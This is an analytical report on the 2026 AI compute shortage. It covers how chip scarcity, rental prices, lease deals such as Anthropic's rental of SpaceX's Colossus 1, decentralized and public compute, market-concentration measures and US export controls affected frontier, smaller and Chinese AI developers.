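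If a new method made the follower's compute in the example go 4 times as far and the leader's 8 times as far, their tenfold gap would become twentyfold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute the most. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so applying the result to frontier models requires an enormous extrapolation. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is also still very large by the study's standards, so it may get most of the benefit.

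Some efficiency methods help at any size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that combining such methods in experiments had the same effect as using up to 3.5 times as much compute. Methods designed for large scale made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. Efficiency therefore makes it easier for small developers to reach any fixed standard, but there is little reason to expect it to close their gap with the leader, which will matter as long as customers care about the difference.

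### New suppliers

Chip sellers would rather have many customers than three. A buyer that takes a third of a seller's output can demand a discount, and some of Nvidia's largest customers also design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Hyperscalers have a reason to back more than one laboratory because nobody knows whose models will win. Three of them have invested in Anthropic while competing with it. This protects already prominent laboratories more than it protects the tenth-largest developer, which still has to find a supplier willing to take it as a customer.

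Neoclouds are the most likely source of compute for smaller developers. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) describes a wave of newcomers that includes former cryptocurrency miners, property companies and the shoemaker Allbirds. Hyperscalers prefer campuses of 100 megawatts or more, so the newcomers look for smaller sites, such as a waste-to-energy plant with 2 megawatts available. In June 2026 a newcomer could order Nvidia's B300 servers with 10 to 20 percent down and receive them in 8 to 16 weeks, whereas lead times in 2025 had exceeded six months. Neoclouds still draw on the same global supply of chips, but they can run them on power that might otherwise have gone unused.

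A site like this can keep a startup going, but it is far too small for frontier training. A rough calculation in the LessWrong discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* equates 300 megawatts with about 200,000 H100s. A 2-megawatt site could therefore run about 1,300, which would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in three months at 40 percent of their nominal 8-bit speed. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run on record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 60 times as many.

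The newcomers' customers also pay more. Established neoclouds borrow at about 9 percent, and newcomers at 11 percent or more. Burch and Margulies find that creditworthy buyers get good prices from large suppliers while weaker buyers get worse prices from small ones, because lenders care about the tenant's credit. This new supply helps small developers survive a shortage without putting them on equal terms. It may not last, because Burch and Margulies expect the newcomers to have three to five years to grow, sell themselves or fail.

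Alternatives to Nvidia's chips have added supply on a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But Google uses TPUs itself, and Anthropic has reserved a great deal of Google's cloud capacity, so small developers may get few of them. TPUs also compete with Nvidia's GPUs for memory and packaging.

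### Training over the internet

Small developers could also pool the chips they already have, but communication between distant chips is slow. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place each work on part of the data, and after every batch they exchange updates so that all copies of the model stay the same. Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

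Engineers have two main ways around this. The first is to give each participant a whole copy of the model, which it trains alone for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of its changes. Participants can take as many as 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The second is to give each participant a slice of the model. A single consumer graphics card can then take part, but participants have to exchange intermediate results continually.

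*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using whole copies to train a model with 72 billion parameters. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023. In principle, anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. *Orion-100B*, Cruz's report on a rival project, puts the cost of renting those at about $50 an hour. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the other approach, which was used to train Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained it at 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized system.

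A standard estimate of the number of operations in a training run is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. The table gives this estimate for these runs and for Consilience 40B, which Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called the largest distributed run up to that time.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 1,050 times as many |
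| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | about 1,700 times as many |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | about 19,000 times as many |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | about 760,000 times as many |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but by far the least training. Its developers trained it on 48 GPUs for about two days to show that the system worked.

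The compute used in distributed training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, distributed runs would catch up in five and a half years. But even the largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. Going from one participant to eight also lowers model quality about as much as cutting compute by a third, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but does not expect such projects to gather enough compute this decade.

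A shortage would make it harder for public training runs to borrow chips, because it raises the value of idle chips. H100s rented for about $2 an hour in June 2026. Somebody who lent eight of them to a public training run for 100 days would give up about $38,000 in rent. Owners of gaming computers would give up less, but their machines are also less useful for training.

The largest companies can also use distributed training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that methods that synchronize less often also make it easier to link distant GPUs in general. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a company could build several smaller data centers near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare and train one model across all of them. If electricity is the bottleneck, the largest companies may gain more from distributed training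 than volunteers.

### Public and donated compute

Governments offer compute to people who could not otherwise afford it. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and educators time on government and donated commercial systems. The European Union's AI factories, built around public supercomputers, also serve startups. One of the largest has JUPITER, a machine in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 of the same chips, and by late 2025 India had made about 38,000 accelerators of various kinds available at subsidized prices. By comparison, OpenAI had about 70 times JUPITER's capacity at the end of 2025.

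JUPITER is still big enough to train a serious model. A team that had the whole machine for three months and ran it at 40 percent of its nominal 8-bit speed could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 30 percent of the total used to train Grok 4. In practice, many projects share the machine. A frontier developer also needs several times as much compute for experiments as for the final run.

The planned European gigafactories would come closer. In November 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion at $1.15 per euro). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would spend as much as the gigafactories' planned budget in less than a year. This comparison understates the gigafactories' relative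 size a little, because Anthropic's bill includes running costs and purchased chips last for years.

Capacity gives a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimated that $30 billion would pay for a site of about a gigawatt, which could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. On that estimate, all seven gigafactories together would have about as much compute as one leading developer had in late 2025. One gigafactory, with a seventh of the money, could support a run about the size of Grok 4's. If a government gave a whole gigafactory to one developer, that developer might stay within a few years of the frontier. If each site instead served hundreds of startups and universities, the seven would support much research but no frontier developer.

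Private donors can be more selective. In August 2026 the Marin project, which began at Stanford University, started training an open model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. The family foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang donated the GPUs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the expected end of the main phase. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the plan at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations over about three months, using 792 GPUs in eleven Nvidia racks. This modest gift would supply nearly six times the compute of Covenant-72B, the largest training run conducted over the internet, but less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. Marin's developers publish their data, code and failed experiments as they go, which makes the project valuable to researchers whether or not the model can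 compete.

### Staying in business without a frontier model

A company that gives up on the frontier can still specialize. Pilz and colleagues expect efficiency gains to push smaller developers to do so, because the leaders keep their advantage in general-purpose models. By 2023, companies had trained small models for finance and programming that scored well below GPT-4 overall but beat it in their own fields. Such leads can be short-lived, because general-purpose models improve every year and may overtake the specialized ones.

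*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make specialist models easier to use. Independent "judge" models would rate thousands of other models, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable one. A small developer would then need to be best at only one thing, and customers could find it without knowing its name. The argument relies heavily on analogies with economics and biology, and several of its proponents work at one AI company, Martian. The paper also acknowledges the main commercial obstacle, that most people prefer a single assistant that does everything.

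The number of AI companies could therefore rise during a shortage while the number of frontier developers fell. Many of these companies would adapt another developer's open-weight model, because that takes much less compute than training one from scratch. If that developer stopped making new models, they could keep using the one they had, but it would fall further behind the frontier each year.

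## Who gained and who lost compute in the 2026 shortage

The compute shortage of 2026 is the best direct test so far of whether scarcity reduces the number of frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have gained compute faster than the rest of the world, and at least one large company that rents out chips charged small customers much more per chip than large customers. But none of the five developers with the most compute stopped training frontier models, and by late November some rental prices were falling.

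### Prices, limits and canceled products

Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones come out. But The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the rental price of Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, rose by about 30 percent between November 2025 and late April 2026 because customers who couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) gives a rise of about 48 percent for Nvidia compute, but doesn't name the chip or the starting date.

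These percentages are less reliable than they look, because advertised prices differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of neocloud transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The 29 percent gap between these measures, taken in about the same week, is nearly as large as the rise The Economist found over five months, so comparing figures from different indexes is a poor guide to how much prices changed.

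Manufacturers could not respond quickly. The Economist found that planned 2026 capital spending at about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment was 45 percent above its 2024 level, compared with 190 percent for the five largest hyperscalers. TSMC needs two to three years to build a factory, and hardware makers feared being left with idle ones. Even a well-funded developer that started looking for compute that spring was late, because by April the three memory makers had sold most of their 2026 output and customers had reserved a good part of Amazon's Trainium4, an accelerator due in 2027.

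AI developers passed much of the shortage on to their customers. In March Anthropic began to count use between 1 and 7 p.m. GMT more heavily against subscribers' limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Its service still failed for an average of about 30 minutes a day in April, and some business customers left for competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. OpenAI, which had already closed Sora, set new daily limits on one of its paid plans. Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant.

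So large developers ran short too, but they had other products and millions of users to squeeze before they touched their next models.

Researchers inside these companies also competed for chips. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, yet Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that it cut the allocation of a team under Noam Shazeer in favor of another project. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring Shazeer back from his own startup. Shortly after the cut, he left for OpenAI. He may have had other reasons, but the episode suggests that a developer short of compute can lose people as well as experiments. Clark and colleagues also found venture capital firms advertising access to AI chips to attract startups, which gave some small companies another way to get chips.

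### Compute deals between rivals

Anthropic was the most visible buyer of compute in 2026. On April 20 it announced a $100 billion agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with nearly a fifth due by the end of the year. Four days later it said Google would invest $40 billion to help Anthropic meet its computing needs. OpenAI renegotiated its partnership with Microsoft so that it could distribute its products through any cloud provider.

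The most unusual deal was with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which had merged into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February. In May, it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, a larger data center nearby, for an initial $1.25 billion a month. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The actual rate was lower by an unknown amount because the deal included part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

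Alderson thinks SpaceX probably rented so much compute to a competitor because there was a real shortage, because it was good at building data centers, and because it wanted to show more revenue before selling shares to the public. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, adds a technical reason. SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 with its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips, so its own laboratory lost little when it rented those machines out.

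The lease has since grown, and the rent was to reach the full $3.1 billion a month from December. Google pays SpaceX another $920 million a month under a lease that runs to June 2029, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic accounted for nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

By November Anthropic seemed ready to leave. One of its executives told stock analysts that the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk first replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, then said that Anthropic wanted to rent much more. If Anthropic does leave, the customer will have ended the most prominent rental between rivals in this shortage, rather than the supplier cutting it off. That would be mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but not about a laboratory with only one supplier.

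### Falling rents and resold servers

Rental prices began to fall in the autumn. The figures below are for three Nvidia chips, listed from oldest to newest, on an index of actual transactions kept by the price-data company Ornn. They come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), and the peak prices are calculated from the percentage falls.

| Chip | Peak | Hourly price at the peak | Hourly price in late November | Fall |
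|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | November 11 | about $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | November 8 | about $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | mid-October | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

The recent decline in GPU rental prices was uneven. In the week to November 28, the implied rental price of the B300 fell again, by 5.7 percent, while that of the B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 and H200 prices also rose that week.

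In November, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The price fell from $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Small customers had therefore been paying roughly 25 to 55 percent more than large ones for the same kind of chip.

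This is the best direct evidence from 2026 that the shortage affected buyers unequally, one of the two conditions under which a shortage pushes developers out. It covers only one provider, and bulk buyers get discounts in most industries. But the premium nearly vanished once chips were easier to find, so scarcity probably caused most of it.

The relief did not extend to everyone who wanted to train a large model. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported Musk's remark that prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive. He had an obvious interest in denying a glut, but the distinction is plausible. A B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so 5,000 B200s running at 40 percent of their nominal speed could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, or about a seventh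 of the total used to train Grok 4. Cheaper small clusters would help a developer run experiments or train a respectable model, but training a frontier model requires the kind of cluster that was still getting more expensive.

SemiAnalysis also said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered these chips to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price at the time. In early December, brokers said some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed and were trying to rent out the excess, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds that one of these startups earns tens of millions of dollars a month and resells capacity that would otherwise sit idle between training runs.

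Resale weakens the argument that long reservations leave everyone else without compute. A startup that signed a multi-year contract out of fear can rent the chips it doesn't need to a developer with no contract. But the known resellers are startups, and they seem to be renting out chips during short gaps in their own schedules. There is no sign yet of a large developer subletting tens of thousands of chips to a small one.

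The shortage did not ease for every small company. In November, startups that rent cloud capacity to run models for customers were still finding it harder to get enough, and some began to buy their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Later that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply." Both reports can be true if the spare servers are in the wrong places or are offered on terms that don't suit companies that need steady capacity every day.

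The reasons the shortage eased are also unclear. SpaceX rents out most of its capacity on short leases and expects a large delivery of new chips in 2027, so it had a strong motive to find customers for its existing chips before then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that a new American rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips in foreign data centers may have freed some capacity for others. Some buyers had also ordered too much. If that was the main cause, part of the 2026 shortage consisted of developers reserving compute because they expected a shortage.

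### Who had the compute when the year began

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and it misses some owners. Other owners' share fell from 37 to 29 percent, but on these figures their total compute more than doubled over the two years, because the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone.

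OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so Epoch AI separately estimated in September 2026 how much compute each of five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The last column of the table gives the main evidence for each estimate.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity |
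| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip holdings, minus cloud and other uses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | an OpenAI memo, known data centers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip holdings, outside estimates of the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | its data centers in Memphis |

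Epoch AI estimated the number of chips in OpenAI's data centers from their power capacity in gigawatts, assuming a mix of Nvidia models and using the power each model draws. It checked the result against OpenAI's reported $16 billion of spending on cloud compute in 2025, which would rent a similar number of chips at plausible prices. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because part of it depends on a competitor's internal guess that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Google's and Meta's chip totals are fairly well known, but nobody outside the companies knows how they divide the chips between their AI laboratories and other uses, such as choosing advertisements. The intervals are wide enough that Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

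These estimates describe the position just before the shortage. No comparable estimates exist yet for the end of 2026, but spending gives a rough idea of what changed. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and almost $10 billion in the third. Even if every chip had cost 30 percent more by then, Anthropic would have had about 2.5 times as much compute as six months earlier. The world's total compute, if it was growing threefold a year, would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in the same time. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 total. Both companies probably ended the year with a larger share of the world's compute than they had at the start.

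The Colossus 1 lease moved compute directly from one frontier developer, SpaceXAI, to another, Anthropic. Based on the December 2025 medians, a transfer of 300,000 H100-equivalents would have raised Anthropic's total by a quarter and cut SpaceXAI's almost in half. SpaceX planned to more than replace the loss by expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

### Whose compute the leaders can take

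The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated in May that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if they take six. The five would have 38 percent of the total in the first case and 51 percent in the second. Epoch AI used slightly different numbers and concluded that the five probably used less than half.

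If that is right, the leaders can keep growing for a while by outbidding other users of compute and needn't take it from one another. How long depends on how much faster they grow than the world does. If a group of developers starts with a share $s$ of all compute, and its compute and the world's grow by factors of $g_f$ and $g_w$ each year, it would use all the compute in the world after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(g_f/g_w)}$$

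years. Epoch AI's example has Anthropic and OpenAI starting with 20 percent and quadrupling their compute every year while the world's triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and have some 80 percent after five. If all five leaders grew that fast from 38 percent, they would use everything in about 3.4 years. They can't literally do that, so well before then they would have to slow to the world's pace, take compute from each other, or persuade the industry to build much more. Epoch AI notes that AI investment was already close to $1 trillion a year and doubts that it can keep accelerating without a dramatic change in the economy.

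Some of this displacement happens inside a single company. Meta's systems for choosing posts and advertisements used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025, by outside estimates, and late that year the company began to give frontier models priority. It could expand its laboratory by taking compute from those systems, without outbidding anyone.

But the other users also include smaller developers of language models, so the five leaders could grow without taking compute from one another and still displace the tenth-largest developer. A shortage of this kind could reduce the number of developers just behind the frontier for years while the group at the front stayed the same.

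### Why the concentration figures disagree

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index can make AI look fragmented or highly concentrated, depending on which shares it is calculated from. Akimitsu's three figures use three different kinds of share. Cen and colleagues' study of the AI supply chain uses another, the share of publicly documented relationships (such as supply deals, investments and partnerships) that involve a given company. The last two rows of the table apply the index to Epoch AI's medians for compute use, first among only the five leaders and then with everyone else counted as many tiny users.

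| What the shares measure | Period | HHI | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud revenue (Akimitsu) | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Number of frontier models released (Akimitsu) | 2025 | about 490 | 20.4 |
| Relationships concerning AI models (Cen and colleagues) | 2022–2026 | about 360 | 27.6 |
| Relationships concerning chips and compute (Cen and colleagues) | 2022–2026 | about 540 | 18.4 |
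| Compute use, five leaders only (from Epoch AI) | December 2025 | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Compute use, whole world (from Epoch AI) | December 2025 | 325 | 31 |

The last two rows use the same estimates and differ only in which firms they count as part of the market. The index can't fall below 2,000 with five firms, so 2,219 shows little more than that the leaders are fairly close in size. The figure of 325 comes from counting an advertising system as a competitor of OpenAI, though the two compete only for chips, not for customers.

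Concentration looks low when measured by the number of models released, because every model counts equally. A developer that releases five models with few users has five times the share of one whose single model serves a billion people. Concentration is higher when measured by cloud revenue, because three companies take most of it. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, and they probably spread their use more widely than people who subscribe to one chatbot.

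Only the count of released models has values over time on Akimitsu's scale. Its value stayed near 500 from 2022 to 2026, so it shows no consolidation, but the 2026 value is based on only 23 models released by July. The measure would also barely change if a developer fell a year behind the frontier but kept releasing models that the database counted.

Cen and colleagues found that the number of organizations in their network grew from late 2022 to mid-2026. They conclude that concentration grew too, because activity at the largest companies increased faster than new companies appeared. Part of their evidence is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all companies have the same number of relationships and close to 1 when one company has them all. They also cite the share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies, which was about 80 percent over the whole period.

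But they also report that the number of equivalent equal firms rose, which means that concentration fell on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Inequality can rise while concentration falls. Suppose two companies have 40 relationships each and two others have 10 each. Later, the leaders have 100 each, the other two still have 10, and sixteen newcomers have joined with 10 each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.43 because the typical company is now further behind the leaders. Yet each leader's share has fallen from 40 to 26 percent, and the number of equivalent equal firms has risen from 2.9 to 6.6. The study is therefore good evidence of growing inequality among a growing number of companies, but weak evidence that the leaders' total share is rising.

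It also measures publicity as much as economic weight. An automated system extracted the relationships from news stories, press releases and company blogs, starting with searches for 36 known model providers. A minor marketing partnership counts as much as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

### Entries and exits since 2023

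Counting frontier developers directly avoids the index but requires deciding which developers were ever at the frontier. At least three American companies that had trained large general-purpose models of their own changed course in 2024, well before the shortage. One new developer, xAI, clearly reached the frontier. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, and Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, also raised very large sums, but a new laboratory counts as a frontier developer only once it has produced a frontier model.

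| Year | Developer | What happened | Compute cost | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind | Google merged its two laboratories | possible | duplicated work under one owner |
| 2024 | Inflection | its founders and most of its staff went to Microsoft | unlikely to be a lack of chips | little revenue, loss of talent |
| 2024 | Adept | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team | probably important | loss of talent |
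| 2024 | Character.AI | Google hired its founders, and it relied more on other developers' models | probably important | loss of talent |
| 2026 | xAI | merged into SpaceX and became a landlord to its rivals | no | technical problems, SpaceX's share sale |

Inflection is the clearest example of a developer that struggled for reasons other than a lack of chips. In 2023 it had raised $1.3 billion and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, one of the largest at the time. It had far more trouble earning money from its free chatbot, Pi, than getting chips. After Microsoft hired most of its staff, Inflection turned to business customers.

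Adept is the closest example of an exit caused by the price of compute. It said that continuing to build its own general-purpose models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. A company that can't raise money for training is short of compute in practice, even when chips are available to buy. But investors also consider whether the product will sell, so the shortage of money may have reflected doubts about demand.

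Character.AI's switch to other developers' models has several explanations. The company said the switch would free resources for improving its own product, which is partly an argument about the cost of training. It was also losing its founders, including Shazeer, at the time. The best-known lawsuits over harm to its young users came later, so they did not cause the decision.

In these exits in 2024, large companies hired the smaller companies' key people and licensed their technology. The smaller companies survived in name, so the number of AI companies stayed the same while the number of developers training large models fell. None of the exits was an ordinary bankruptcy, and there was no formal merger for the authorities to block.

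xAI's merger did not reduce the number of frontier developers, since SpaceX had no laboratory of its own. Renting out Colossus 1 could have been the first step of a withdrawal, as Alderson's title suggests, but the planned expansion of Colossus 2 points the other way.

### Separating the shortage from other causes

The absence of exits among the five leaders in 2026, compared with at least three exits in 2024, does not show that shortages are harmless, because the companies that left in 2024 were small and young, while the five leaders have enormous revenue, a rich parent company or both. Since those three left without a shortage on the scale of 2026, three similar exits in 2027 would not by themselves show that the shortage was the cause.

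It may also be too early to see any exits caused by the shortage. Rents for the newest chips peaked only in October and November, and developers with leases from 2025 may not have had to renew them yet.

The shortage helped Anthropic and OpenAI gain a larger share of compute, but Epoch AI also considers them the most likely source of the tight supply, because their customers' demand grew so fast. That demand gave them the revenue to buy more compute. Their share would have increased even if chips had been plentiful, so scarcity doesn't explain the whole increase. Without the shortage, smaller developers might have grown more, or they might have lost customers to the same two companies.

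A fair test would compare similar developers that the shortage hit differently, which could be found by looking at lease dates. Suppose two laboratories of similar size and quality had two-year leases, one ending in September 2025 and the other in October 2026. The first renewed before the rise and the second near the peak, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models. If laboratories that renewed late cut back on training much more often than those that renewed early, scarcity would be the likely cause. Small private developers seldom publish their leases, so only landlords and lenders may be able to make the comparison.

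## What restricted chip supply has done to Chinese and open-weight developers

The United States has restricted Chinese companies' access to the best accelerators since October 2022, while American developers could buy as many as they could afford. The export controls are therefore a longer and more unequal test of scarcity than the shortage of 2026. Four years later, several Chinese developers still release models about as good as the best American models from a few months earlier. But they have relied on American chips in other countries and on the outputs of American models, and both became harder to get in late 2026.

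### What the controls deny

The US first required licenses for exporting advanced chips to China. In November 2023 it extended the requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to another country, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Some legal supply remains, since exporters can apply to sell Nvidia's H200 to Chinese customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists several conditions, including that the total processing power exported must not exceed half of what American customers receive.

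These rules governed who could receive chips, so a Chinese developer could still rent them in a data center in a third country. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to restrict such rentals, which took effect on November 19, 2026 (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced American chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Centers that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions." This puts pressure on data center operators, who risk losing their own supply of American chips if they keep large Chinese customers.

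The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The limit applies to all of a center's Chinese customers combined, and centers that share work over a network count as one.

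### Training with less compute

Chinese developers have trained competitive models with little compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some models from 2025 and early 2026. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
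| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score and DeepSeek's model came out five months later, when everyone's methods had improved. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are also speculative.

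Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are a fairer comparison. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train, scored 1.8 points higher and came out almost six months earlier. If training efficiency quadruples every year, six months of progress accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of nearly six to explain.

Some of the rest comes from design. Many Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, so each token takes roughly as much computation as in a model a tenth its size. But American developers can use the same design, so it doesn't explain a lasting advantage. Distillation could also explain some of the difference. Epoch AI guessed that it can make up for a severalfold gap in compute, which is consistent with a factor of six.

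Z.ai is still looking for savings of this kind. In November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Chinese chips and rented American ones

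Z.ai has also partly switched on a data center that runs on Chinese chips. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, instead rents compute abroad for training. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model.

The new rule therefore threatens Moonshot more directly. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

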